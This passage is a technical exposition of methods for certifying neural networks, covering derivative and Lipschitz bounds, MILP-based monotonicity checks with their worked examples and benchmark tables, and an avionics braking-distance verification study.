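For inputs from −1 to 1, both units of the small network are unstable, so the lower bound on the derivative is −1.5, as in Archer and Wang's calculation, and the upper bound is 2. The lower bound again comes from the combination of states that no input produces, because the calculation treats s₁ and s₂ as independent and no longer contains x. Since the interval [−1.5, 2] includes both negative and positive values, it can't establish whether the network is monotonic. But its largest absolute value, 2, is the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for the network.

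With more layers, Fast-Lip repeats this step. It computes an interval for each entry of a partial product such as W₂D₁W₁, multiplies these intervals by the next layer's states and weights, and adds up the worst cases. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes the method as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) applies the same combination to general activations by multiplying each end point of one interval by each end point of the other and keeping the smallest and largest of the four products.

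Weng and colleagues compared the robustness radii from both methods on handwritten-digit classifiers with 1,024 units per layer. The table gives averages over 100 images. The last column uses a much older Lipschitz constant, the product of the weight matrices' norms, which holds for the whole input space.

| Layers | Fast-Lin, from outputs | Fast-Lip, from derivatives | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
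| 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0251 | 0.0026 |
| 3 | 0.0222 | 0.0124 | 0.00007 |
| 4 | 0.0082 | 0.0026 | 0.00001 |

Fast-Lip's radius is 81 percent of Fast-Lin's with two layers but only 32 percent with four. Fast-Lip did better on the two-layer network when the limit applied to the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest, certifying a total change of 5.10 compared with 3.88 for Fast-Lin. In general, though, bounding derivatives is an indirect way to certify robustness, which concerns outputs, but a direct way to certify monotonicity.

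### RecurJac

Interval arithmetic loses information whenever two entries of a partial product depend on the same state. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(2 − x) − 6), for x from −1 to 1.

Both inner units are always on, so this expression equals ReLU(x). If s is the state of the outer unit, the derivatives of the output with respect to the two inner units are 2s and s. Interval arithmetic replaces them with [0, 2] and [0, 1]. Because the second inner unit has weight −1 on x, the resulting bound on the slope is [−1, 2]. The true slope is 2s − s = s, which lies in [0, 1].

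*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids this loss wherever the sign of the intermediate derivative is known. Suppose the output's derivative with respect to some unit is never negative. The slope is then lowest when the unit is on if its incoming weight is negative, and off if the weight is positive. The unit's worst state can therefore be found without computing the size of the derivative. RecurJac fixes the unit in that state and merges the two neighbouring weight matrices into one, which leaves the Jacobian of a network with one layer fewer. It then repeats the procedure on that Jacobian. In the example, the merged weight is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, and the bound becomes [0, 1]. If the sign of the derivative is unknown, RecurJac uses the plain interval, as Fast-Lip does.

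The recursion multiplies the running time by at most the number of layers. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, it raised the average certified radius from 0.0188 to 0.0240 for random target labels. On a network of the same size trained on attacked images, it raised the radius from 0.053 to 0.086.

RecurJac's robustness test also refines the radius formula. Points close to x₀ lie in smaller boxes, which have smaller Lipschitz constants. If L(t) is the constant for the box of half-width t, then g changes by at most the integral of L(t) from 0 to r, which is never more than L(r)·r. In the loan example, L(t) is 0.5 up to t = 0.2 and 2 beyond that. The integral reaches the lead of 0.08 at r = 0.16, so there is no longer any need to guess the right box. In the experiments, a sum over 30 steps replaced the integral.

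The program can multiply the matrices from the output backwards or from the input forwards. The forward direction usually gives slightly tighter bounds, because the limits on the first layers' units are the most accurate. But it needs a separate run for each input feature, while the backward direction needs one for each output. On a ten-layer network for small colour photographs, the backward version took 10.5 seconds per Lipschitz constant on one processor core, while two forward versions took one hour and five hours.

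Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to a monotonicity check, though they did not use the term. They looked for regions in which the gradient of a digit classifier's score for "1" is never zero. It was enough to show that the derivative with respect to one pixel keeps its sign throughout the region, which also means that the score is monotone in that pixel. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers, using an activation with slope 0.3 instead of 0 for negative inputs, and examined 500 images of the digit 1. For the two-layer network, the bounds proved a fixed sign over the entire input space. The region with a provably fixed sign shrank steadily as depth increased.

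### Sloped bounds on the backward graph

Shi and colleagues turned these special-purpose recursions into ordinary bound propagation by attaching a second graph of operations to the network. The original, *forward* graph computes the input of each unit. The *backward* graph uses these inputs to multiply out the chain rule, starting at the output. The combined graph takes x as input and returns the Jacobian, which a bound propagation program can bound like the output of any other network, given linear bounds for each operation.

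The only new operation inside the chain rule is the product of an uncertain derivative J and an uncertain state s. Suppose earlier steps have shown that J lies between A and B. When A ≥ 0, the product sJ lies between 0 and J, and when B ≤ 0, it lies between J and 0. These bounds are already linear in J. When A < 0 < B, the exact limits are

min(J, 0) ≤ sJ ≤ max(J, 0).

The upper limit is the ReLU of J, and the lower limit is a ReLU turned upside down. Shi and colleagues therefore replace each with the straight line between its end points, as verifiers do for the upper side of an ordinary ReLU:

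A·(B − J)/(B − A) ≤ sJ ≤ B·(J − A)/(B − A).

Shi and colleagues proved that no other lines in J are tighter. RecurJac uses flat lines for the same case, A ≤ sJ ≤ B, and if Shi and colleagues' program uses these instead of the sloped lines, it computes the same bounds as RecurJac. The sloped lines enclose exactly half the area of the flat ones. Unlike the flat bounds, which contain only numbers, they also keep J in the formula, so the program can substitute the expression for J from the neighbouring layer and let terms cancel.

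The difference shows in a network with two hidden layers:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − 0.5) + ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) − 0.5).

For x from −1 to 1, this function never falls, and its slope is always 0 or 1. Let t be the state of the unit ReLU(x), and let s₁ and s₂ be the states of the two outer units. The remaining unit is always on, so

slope = t·(s₁ − s₂) + s₂.

The factor J = s₁ − s₂ lies between −1 and 1. With the flat bound t·J ≥ −1, the slope is at least −1. The sloped bound is t·J ≥ (J − 1)/2, which gives

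slope ≥ (s₁ − s₂ − 1)/2 + s₂ = (s₁ + s₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −0.5.

The upper bound improves from 2 to 1.5. Neither lower bound proves monotonicity, but multiplying forwards from the input does in this example, because the slope is then s₁·t + s₂·(1 − t) and neither product can be negative. Sloped lines make no difference on the two-unit running example. That network has a single hidden layer, so J is a fixed weight whose sign is known, and Fast-Lip, RecurJac and the newer method all return [−1.5, 2].

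### Tighter constants, and monotonicity for one person at a time

Shi and colleagues first tested networks on artificial data. With 32 units per layer, the networks were small enough that an exact solver could sometimes finish. The table gives local Lipschitz constants, so lower is better.

| Layers | Exact | Product of norms | RecurJac | Shi, without splitting | Shi, with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
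| 2 | 15.42 | 29.25 | 15.45 | 16.00 | 15.42 |
| 4 | 12.32 | 36.99 | 13.95 | 13.24 | 12.36 |
| 8 | no result in 1,000 seconds | 180.87 | 195.16 | 35.64 | 30.32 |

With two layers, RecurJac was slightly closer to the exact value than the sloped bounds without splitting. The argument that sloped lines are at least as good assumes that both methods start with the same limits on the units' states, but separate programs may start with different ones. With eight layers, RecurJac's constant was worse than the crude product of norms, and the sloped bounds reduced it by more than 80 percent.

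Splitting treats the two states of an unstable unit separately, as a MILP solver does, and keeps the worse of the two Jacobian bounds. On a multilayer network for handwritten digits with 20 units per hidden layer, the average constant over 100 test images was 1,091 for RecurJac, 688 for the sloped bounds and 397 after up to a minute of splitting. These constants limit the change in each label's score. One label's lead over another can shrink twice as fast, so some of a lead of 10 would remain after changing every pixel by up to 0.0046 using RecurJac's constant, 0.0073 using the sloped bounds and 0.0126 using splitting, provided the box is large enough to include those changes. RecurJac took 0.2 seconds per image, and the sloped bounds took 5 seconds.

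On a larger, convolutional digit network, the constant fell from 12,515 to 5,473, and a minute of splitting lowered it by only another 0.3 percent. The new bounds also worked on networks for colour photographs that were too large for RecurJac's program. However, a smaller constant can still be too large to be useful. On a six-layer network it was about 1.05 million, compared with 12.5 million for RecurJac's flat bounds, and a lead of 10 would then survive changes of only about 0.000005. Shi and colleagues acknowledged that they could not yet handle networks with tens of convolutional layers.

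The monotonicity results come from the census experiment in which one feature varies over its whole range while a person's other features stay fixed. The network had hidden layers of 512 units and predicted whether a person has a high income. The table gives the percentage of 100 test people for whom each method proved that the predicted score rises with the feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
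|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 95 | 98 |
| Years of education | 55 | 58 |
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Capital loss | 4 | 7 |
| Capital gain | 0 | 5 |

Neither method proved a falling score for anyone. For the 60 people without a certificate for age, the score may fall at some ages, or the bounds may be too loose to rule this out. Shi and colleagues concluded that the network had learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the bounds alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct. Their test also required a slope strictly above zero, so a network with a flat stretch would fail it even with exact bounds.

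Each of these certificates holds only for one person's values of the other features, so the 98 percent for working hours does not certify the whole network. A global certificate requires a lower bound on the derivative over a box in which all features vary, and many more units are unstable over that box.

Splitting units does not always help with such a box. When Shi and colleagues' program fixes the state of one unit, it leaves the limits on the other units unchanged. In the running example, the cases still include the impossible one where the first unit is off and the second is on, so the lower bound remains −1.5 however many units the program splits. Cutting the input interval works better, and one cut at x = 0 proves that the small network is monotone. From −1 to 0, both units are off and the slope is 0. From 0 to 1, the first unit is on and the second is unstable, so the slope lies in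 [0.5, 2].

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used verifier that combines derivative bounds with input splitting. It uses the chain rule to add the derivatives to the network's computation graph, bounds them the same way it bounds outputs, and splits the input box into smaller pieces where the result is inconclusive. It can process tens of thousands of these pieces at once on a graphics processor.

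### Linear bounds for barrier functions

Engineers need derivative bounds for another kind of certificate. A *control barrier function* B assigns a number to every state x of a machine, such as the position and speed of a cart. All states with B(x) ≥ 0 must be safe, and in each of them some permitted control u must satisfy

∇B(x)·v(x, u) + α·B(x) ≥ 0,

where ∇B is the vector of derivatives of B, v is the rate at which the state changes, and α is a positive constant. At the edge of the region B is zero, so the condition requires a control that keeps B from falling, and the machine can stay inside. Monotonicity in feature k is a simpler condition of the same form. There v is always a unit step in direction k, and the second term is missing.

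*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds each derivative of a neural barrier function B by linear functions of the input x instead of constants. The program can add these functions to linear bounds on v and B, so terms in x can cancel before it computes the worst case.

For products they use McCormick's inequalities from 1976. If p ≥ a and q ≥ b, then (p − a)·(q − b) ≥ 0, and therefore

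pq ≥ a·q + b·p − a·b.

The upper limits on p and q give a second inequality in the same way, and any weighted average of the two is also valid. For a derivative J between A and B and a state s between 0 and 1, the two inequalities are sJ ≥ A·s and sJ ≥ J − B·(1 − s). Weighting the first by B/(B − A) and the second by −A/(B − A) cancels s and gives exactly the lower line of Shi and colleagues. Keeping s can be useful, though, because s depends on x.

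On the small network, for example, s₁ ≥ x/2 and s₂ ≤ (x + 1)/1.5 hold for all x from −1 to 1, so

2s₁ − 1.5s₂ ≥ x − (x + 1) = −1.

This is better than −1.5 because the bounds reflect that the second unit is on only at higher values of x, where the first is on too. It's still far from the true minimum of 0, so the program would have to split the interval.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and halve a piece across its longest edge whenever its bounds are inconclusive. They compared their program with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, on networks with the smooth activation tanh. On two problems with layers of 64 units, dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, while the new program took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two harder problems. The new program verified the larger of these, with layers of 128,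 256 and 128 units, in 145 seconds. On a problem with a control input, it took 36 minutes and examined about 3 million pieces, even though the network's layers had only 64 units each.

Cutting the input region into pieces works particularly well for smooth activations. The slope of tanh hardly changes over a small piece, so the bounds become exact as the pieces shrink. A ReLU's slope still jumps from 0 to 1 on any piece that contains its kink. This is harmless when the network's slope is non-negative on both sides of the kink, as in the small network. But where several kinks coincide, the error can persist. For the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), these methods return slopes from −1 to 1 on every interval around 0, however short.

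### Second derivatives and convexity

Applying the chain rule once more gives second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) credits Entesari and colleagues with bounds on second derivatives. It also describes ∂-CROWN, which extends linear bound propagation to networks trained to solve differential equations and bounds how far each network is from satisfying its equation.

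Bounds on second derivatives can certify concavity or convexity, just as bounds on first derivatives certify monotonicity. If ∂²f/∂x_k² is never positive on a box, f is concave in feature k there, which means it has diminishing returns in that feature. For f to be convex in several features jointly, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to those features must be positive semidefinite throughout the box. This holds if the lower bound of each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the largest absolute values of the other entries in its row.

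These tests need a smooth activation. A ReLU network's second derivative is zero on each linear piece and undefined at the kinks, the only places where the slope changes. A test that ignored the kinks would wrongly classify the small network as convex, although its slope falls from 2 to 0.5. Replacing ReLU(z) with the smooth function ln(1 + e¹⁰ᶻ)/10 spreads each kink over a short stretch. Bounding the two units separately over inputs from −1 to 1 then puts the second derivative between about −3.75 and 5, so its sign is still undetermined. Over inputs from 0.4 to 0.6, the same calculation gives bounds of −3.70 and −2.60, which proves diminishing returns there because both are negative.

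A bound on the second derivative can also turn slopes at single points into a monotonicity proof. If the second derivative never exceeds C in absolute value, then for any test point p

f′(x) ≥ f′(p) − C·|x − p|,

so a positive slope at p guarantees a non-negative slope up to a distance of f′(p)/C. In the smoothed network C is 5, and the slope at x = 0.25 is about 1.73, so that one point covers a distance of 0.35 on each side. At x = −1 the slope is only 0.00009 and the distance shrinks to 0.00002. If the slope were exactly zero, a test point would cover nothing but itself.

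## 2020 to 2024: proving or enforcing monotonicity in ordinary trained networks

Interval and linear bounds on the derivative cannot prove that the small network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) is monotone for x from −1 to 1 unless the program splits the interval into smaller ones. An exact solver can, because it tracks which ReLUs can be on or off together for the same input. In 2020 two groups used exact solvers to guarantee monotonicity in ordinary ReLU networks. Liu and colleagues computed the network's lowest slope and retrained the network until that slope was no longer negative. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, used a solver to correct each prediction of a network that was not itself monotone.

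### The lowest slope as a mixed-integer program

Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Its slope in feature k is

Σ aᵢ wᵢₖ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. The weights are constants, so the slope is linear in the states and a MILP solver can minimise it. Liu and colleagues make each state a yes-or-no variable and connect it to the input with two inequalities:

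wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢ·sᵢ,

wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ·(1 − sᵢ),

where lᵢ < 0 and uᵢ > 0 are the limits of the unit's input over the whole domain. If sᵢ = 0, the first inequality forces the unit's input to be at most 0. If sᵢ = 1, the second forces it to be at least 0. The program needs only one copy of the network, so it has half as many yes-or-no variables as the program that compares the outputs of two copies.

For the small network it is:

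minimise 2s₁ − 1.5s₂ for x between −1 and 1 and s₁, s₂ in {0, 1}, where

x ≤ s₁, x ≥ −(1 − s₁),

x − 0.5 ≤ 0.5s₂, x − 0.5 ≥ −1.5(1 − s₂).

If s₁ and s₂ may take any value from 0 to 1, the minimum slope is −1, at x = 0 with s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 2/3. This bound is tighter than the −1.5 from intervals because x still links the two states, but it is negative, so it doesn't yet establish monotonicity. The solver then splits on s₂. With s₂ = 0, the slope is 2s₁, which can't be negative. With s₂ = 1, x must be at least 0.5, which rules out s₁ = 0 and leaves a slope of 0.5. The exact minimum is therefore 0, and the network is monotone.

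A solver can sometimes stop before finding the exact minimum. It keeps a lower bound on the minimum as it works, and the proof is complete once that bound reaches zero. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical with around 1,000 yes-or-no variables.

The program can reject a monotone network where several kinks coincide, much as the chain rule can fail at a kink, because both states of a unit satisfy the inequalities when its input is exactly 0. Trained weights rarely make kinks coincide exactly.

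For smooth activations, Liu and colleagues replace the activation's slope with a step function that bounds it from below when the weight product aᵢwᵢₖ is positive and from above when the product is negative. Each step needs its own binary variable, so a more accurate bound requires a larger optimization problem.

### Raising a penalty until the proof succeeds

Solving a MILP at every training step would take far too long. During training, Liu and colleagues instead penalise negative slopes at random inputs. They add to the usual training loss λ times the average of

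Σₖ max(0, −∂f/∂xₖ)²,

where the sum covers the chosen features. Each step uses 1,024 new points drawn uniformly from the whole input domain, so the penalty also acts where there are no data. When training has converged, the solver looks for the lowest slope. If it is negative, they multiply λ by ten and train again.

The penalty makes it likely that the solver can prove the network monotonic. Nothing guarantees that the loop will end with an accurate network. With a large λ, training sometimes failed at the normal learning rate, which had to be reduced until training worked.

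They also found that this penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small positive margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −∂f/∂xₖ)², could not have corrected this, because it is constant for all slopes above −b. Using max(0, b − ∂f/∂xₖ)² instead would push slopes up to b, as intended, but would also penalise harmless flat stretches, like the one in the small network from −1 to 0.

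Random points cover a high-dimensional space poorly, so for a data set with 276 features, Liu and colleagues added a linear layer to compress the features that have no monotonicity requirement into ten numbers.

### Two layers at a time

With more hidden layers, the slope is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and states. A linear program cannot contain products of variables, so Liu and colleagues considered replacing each product of states with a new yes-or-no variable, but a network with three hidden layers of 20 units already has 20·20·20 = 8,000 such products.

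They therefore cut a deep network into blocks with one hidden layer each and check every block with the program above. If no block's outputs fall when its inputs rise, the same is true of the whole network. The solver checks each block over a box that contains every output the previous block can produce.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If one block computes 1 − x and the next computes 1 − y, the network returns x, which is monotone, although both blocks fail the check. To avoid such cases, Liu and colleagues apply the penalty to every block during training. Single-layer blocks would be even easier to check, but the check would depend only on the signs of the weights.

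The blocks must also carry features that have no monotonicity requirement, so at each boundary between blocks, Liu and colleagues disconnect half of the units from the monotone features and let later blocks use these units freely. They say their method works with arbitrary architectures, which is accurate for networks with one hidden layer. But a deep network trained without the method need not consist of monotone blocks, so the method would usually have to retrain it.

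### Accuracy and solving time

Liu and colleagues compared their certified networks with designs that are monotone by construction, including networks with non-negative weights, min-max networks and deep lattice networks. The first three rows give test accuracy in percent, and the last gives the root-mean-square error, where lower is better. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Monotone features | Non-negative weights | Min-max | Deep lattice | Liu and colleagues |
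|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offences (COMPAS) | 4 of 13 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| Loan defaults | 5 of 28 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Chest disease | 2 of 4, plus an X-ray | 64.7 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Comments on blog posts | 8 of 276 | 0.168 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.158 |

The certified networks came first every time, by small margins. On COMPAS, the lead of 0.9 points over the lattice network amounts to about 11 of the 1,235 people in the test set. The certified network led on chest disease because Liu and colleagues trained the network that extracts features from the X-rays together with the rest, while the lattice network had to use fixed features. When they fixed the features, their accuracy fell to 62.3 percent, the lowest of all the methods they tried. The certified networks were smaller, though. The one for loan defaults had 8,502 parameters, compared with 29,949 for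 the lattice network.

The networks were also allowed negative weights, and they had them. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths from a monotone feature to the output had a negative product of weights. In three others, the share was between 28 and 43 percent, so all four networks would have failed the sign check.

For a two-layer network with 100 units in its first layer, the proof took less than 4 seconds on COMPAS, using a machine with 48 processor cores.

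Liu and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 2 and 7. Convolutional layers reduced the image to two numbers, A and B, and a small final part of the network turned these into probabilities. Liu and colleagues required the probability of the first digit to rise with A and fall with B, and the reverse for the second digit. Under projected gradient descent attacks, these networks were more accurate than networks without the requirement. The attacks tested robustness but did not certify it. The monotonicity certificate covers only the step from A and B to the probabilities, and does not limit how much A and B can change when someone alters the pixels.

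### A monotone envelope around any network

Sivaraman and colleagues called their tool COMET. It builds a monotone function from any network f by taking a maximum. In the notation for partial monotonicity, with chosen features x_α and remaining features r, the *upper envelope* is

F(x_α, r) = the highest value of f(v, r) over all v ≤ x_α in the domain.

If the chosen features increase, every v that was allowed before is still allowed, and others may be added. The maximum over a larger set cannot be lower, so F never decreases, whatever f is. The *lower envelope* is the minimum of f(v, r) over all v ≥ x_α, and it is monotone by a similar argument.

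With several monotone features, the solver has to vary them together, because searching along one feature at a time can break monotonicity. Suppose it did so and took the higher result. From (3, 5), let it find highest values of 8 at (1, 5) and 9 at (3, 3), so the prediction is 9. From (7, 5), let it find 8 at (1, 5) and 7 at (7, 2), so the prediction is 8. The prediction would then fall from 9 to 8 as the first feature rises from 3 to 7. A joint search from (7, 5) also considers (3, 3) and returns at least 9.

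The two envelopes can differ greatly. The small network is already monotone, so both envelopes equal f. Adding the narrow notch from the first section lowers the output to −0.198 at x = 0.301. The upper envelope fills the notch with the constant 0.601 and changes nothing else. The lower envelope reduces every output to the left of the notch to −0.198, including the output of 0.6 at x = 0.3. For a narrow spike, the roles would be reversed. COMET uses whichever envelope has the smaller error on the training data.

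The upper envelope also preserves global robustness. Suppose that f changes by at most δ between any two inputs whose features all differ by at most ε, and let x and y be two such inputs. Let v be the input at which f equals the envelope's value at x. Let w be the input that takes the smaller of v's and y's values in each chosen feature and matches y in the rest. The envelope's value at y is a maximum over inputs that include w, and w is within ε of v, so the envelope at y is at most δ below the envelope at x. Exchanging x and y gives the other direction. Robustness around a single input does not carry over in this way, because the envelope's value at x may come from an input far away.

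### A solver call for every prediction

Sivaraman and colleagues saw no compact way to write down the envelope, so COMET computes it one prediction at a time. For each new input, an optimising SMT solver searches for the highest output over all lower values of the monotone features. This is the individual monotonicity problem around one input. It is much smaller than a search over pairs of inputs because all the other features are fixed.

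They measured the difference in running time on a network with only three layers of 12 units, which predicts the fuel economy of cars from data such as weight and engine displacement. The envelope added a few seconds per prediction. Finding the pair of inputs with the largest drop in output took 48.29 minutes for a single monotone feature.

Which approach takes less computation depends on how often people use the network. At three seconds each, about 970 predictions take as long as that one search. The search would only show whether the network is monotone, while the envelope also corrects it. But a lender who certifies a network once, as Liu and colleagues do, can then score millions of applicants at normal speed. COMET needs the solver in the deployed system, and the solver's running time grows with the network and can be exponential in the worst case. If the solver runs out of time, returning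 the best output found so far would no longer guarantee monotonicity.

The corrections can also be hard to explain to the people they affect. An applicant may receive the score that the network gives to an imaginary applicant with a lower income, because that score is higher.

### Violations before and after retraining

The unconstrained networks violated monotonicity often. The table gives the share of test points for which the solver found a violation, either a better output at lower values or a worse one at higher values. It then gives the test error or accuracy of the original network, of its envelope, and of the envelope after retraining. (For features that should lower the output, such as weight, the directions are reversed.)

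| Prediction and monotone features | Points with a violation | Original | Envelope | Retrained, with envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy: weight | 6% | 9.33 | 9.19 | 8.92 |
| Fuel economy: weight, displacement, horsepower | 55% | 9.33 | 9.63 | 8.81 |
| House prices: number of rooms | 8% | 14.37 | 14.19 | 11.54 |
| House prices: crime rate | 17% | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |
| Heart disease: blood pressure, cholesterol | 99% | 85% | 85% | 86% |

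The first four rows give mean squared errors and the last gives accuracies. On census data, about 1 percent of points had a violation for one feature and 20 percent for another, though the paper's tables are inconsistent about which feature had which rate. Accuracy on this data was 84 percent with or without the envelope.

A network can have a violation rate of 99 percent and still be accurate because the solver searches the whole range of a feature, and a single dip anywhere in that range can count as a violation for many patients. The envelope corrects these dips with little loss of accuracy because a correction changes a classification only if it moves the score across the decision threshold.

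To retrain the network, COMET finds the inputs above and below each training point that violate monotonicity most, and adds them to the training data. Their true labels are unknown, so in classification COMET gives them the training point's label. In regression, it averages the network's predictions at the training point and the two new inputs, and uses that average as the label for all three. Over 40 rounds, this reduced the number of test points with violations by 62 percent on average. It removed all of them in one case, but for heart disease with two features the average number only fell from 60 to 40. Retraining therefore gives no guarantee by itself, and COMET still needs the envelope.

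The errors in the table come from three splits of small data sets, with standard deviations between 1.8 and 3.5, so most of the differences are within the noise. The gains on house prices are the largest. On fuel economy with three monotone features, COMET had an error of 8.81, against 10.14 for a min-max network and 13.34 for a deep lattice network, both of which are monotone by construction. Sivaraman and colleagues also tried selecting the retrained network with the fewest violations instead of the smallest training error. The envelope of that network was less accurate than the envelope of the original network, so selecting for fewer violations can reduce accuracy even when the true relationship is monotone.

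### Braking distance and discrete inputs

Both methods aim for a network or a prediction rule with no violations. Engineers at Airbus instead asked how much of the input space contains violations. Ducoffe (2022) explains in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that their physical models for predicting an aircraft's braking distance after landing take too much memory and computing time to run on board. A small neural network can approximate the physical model. One safety requirement is that the predicted distance must not shrink when the brakes get worse.

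Vidot's doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), describes the study in full, which first appeared as a conference paper the same year. The network has 15 inputs, 13 of them discrete, and two hidden layers of 30 and 29 ReLUs. Ten of the discrete inputs describe four brakes, two on each side. Each brake is normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released, in order of increasing severity. One state of the aircraft is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode.

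Slopes are of little use here. For each mode, the network receives the number of brakes in that mode and the difference between left and right. Changing one left brake from normal to altered therefore changes four inputs, two for normal and two for altered, and some rise while others fall. The slope between permitted values also doesn't matter. If x could only be a multiple of 0.1, the small network with the notch at 0.301 would satisfy every monotonicity requirement, but a slope check would reject it.

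Vidot therefore compares outputs, using the two-copy encoding and a MILP solver. The inputs do not distinguish the two brakes on one side, so each side has 15 possible states and the aircraft has 15·15 = 225. Among these there are 10,800 pairs in which the second state is worse than the first. For each pair, the solver answers up to two questions about the remaining inputs, which both copies share:

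1. Is there a case in which the predicted distance falls although the brakes get worse? If not, the requirement holds for this pair throughout.
2. If there is, is there also a case in which the distance does not fall? If not, the network violates the requirement throughout.

If both answers are yes, the requirement holds in part. The program then divides the range of the remaining inputs into smaller cells and repeats both questions for each one. The share of cells with violations throughout is a lower bound on the share of the space where monotonicity fails. Adding the undecided cells gives an upper bound.

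| Round | Cells in the full division | Share with violations, at least | Share with violations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The second round covers the other discrete inputs, and the last three divide the two continuous inputs more and more finely. Only undecided cells go on to the next round, so the solver examined roughly 940,000 cells, based on the published percentages. That is less than one percent of the number of cells in the final division. The analysis took under 10 hours on a laptop.

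### What a measured violation is good for

A complete verifier would have reported "not monotone" with one counterexample. That result is of limited use to an aircraft manufacturer because it doesn't show whether the fault is rare or affects half of all landings. Vidot points out that aviation authorities certify whole systems, so a component that fails for some inputs can still be acceptable if the system prevents or contains the consequences. In one such design, a monitor passes control to a simpler, conventionally certified function whenever the inputs enter a region where the network is not trustworthy. To build that monitor, engineers need to know where the region is, and the analysis gives them this as a list of cells.

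Vidot also objects to enforcing monotonicity everywhere, because the restriction could make the network less accurate and an aircraft system has other requirements to meet. A network that violates monotonicity in 1.6 percent of the space but has a reliable fallback may be a better component than one that is monotonic everywhere.

The percentage gives every combination of brake states and conditions the same weight, but most landings happen with four normal brakes, so the share of actual landings affected could be much higher or lower. It also counts a one-centimetre drop the same as a hundred-metre drop, and Vidot suggests measuring the size of the drops next. Each violation involves two brake states. The prediction for at least one is wrong, but the analysis doesn't show which, so a cautious monitor would have to treat both as unreliable.

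Monotonicity alone does not make the predictions safe either, because a monotone network could underestimate every distance. Ducoffe describes how it can help to rule this out. Suppose the physical model g and the network f both never fall as the inputs rise. Take a box with lowest corner p and highest corner q. If f(p) ≥ g(q), then for every x in the box

f(x) ≥ f(p) ≥ g(q) ≥ g(x),

so a single comparison proves that the network never underestimates the distance anywhere in the box. Finitely many comparisons can cover the whole domain. The method makes the network very cautious, though. In the experiment Ducoffe reports, the root-mean-square error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for a network trained without the guarantee.

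*Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues, 2024) presents an extended version of the braking study and suggests that future regulations may require formal verification of partial monotonicity. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024), a presentation, again lists partial monotonicity among the requirements for networks that replace physical models. It also describes a faster way to organise such checks, tested on robustness. An attack first looks for counterexamples, linear bounds then prove the easy cases, and the MILP solver handles the rest. On a network that predicts stress in aircraft parts, with two hidden layers of 165 units, about 45 percent of 1,000 test points failed the robustness requirement. The attack found all of these failures, so the solver had only a few points left to prove.

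### Monotonicity checks in 2025 and 2026

A certificate of this kind is valid only for the exact weights the solver examined, so an ordinary network has to be verified again after any update. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) gives this as an advantage of layers that are monotone by construction, which remain monotone at every step of training.

Monotonicity is especially hard to preserve in federated learning, where several organisations train copies of a network on their private data and a server combines the copies, typically by averaging their weights. Averaging the weights of two monotone networks can produce a network that is not monotone. For example, ReLU(3x) and −3·ReLU(−x) never decrease as x increases. Their first weights, 3 and −1, average to 1, and their second weights, 1 and −3, average to −1. The averaged network is therefore −ReLU(x),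 which decreases wherever x is positive.

*Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) presents two ways for the server to check the combined network without any data. The first extends the derivative MILP to any depth without a separate variable for every path. At each unit, McCormick's upper and lower inequalities describe the product of the unit's state s and the derivative J that arrives there. Because s must be 0 or 1, they force the product to be exactly 0 or J; if s could take values in between, they would only bound it. The encoding needs only one binary variable per unit, so three hidden layers of 20 units need 60 binary variables instead of 8,000, and the network doesn't have to be cut into blocks.

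Even so, the solver did not finish within 90 seconds per monotonicity rule on networks with only 80 yes-or-no variables. Almost every unit was unstable over the full input box. Liu and colleagues had needed less than 4 seconds for 100 units, but the networks they timed had a single hidden layer and had been trained with the slope penalty. It is unclear from these two results which difference matters more.

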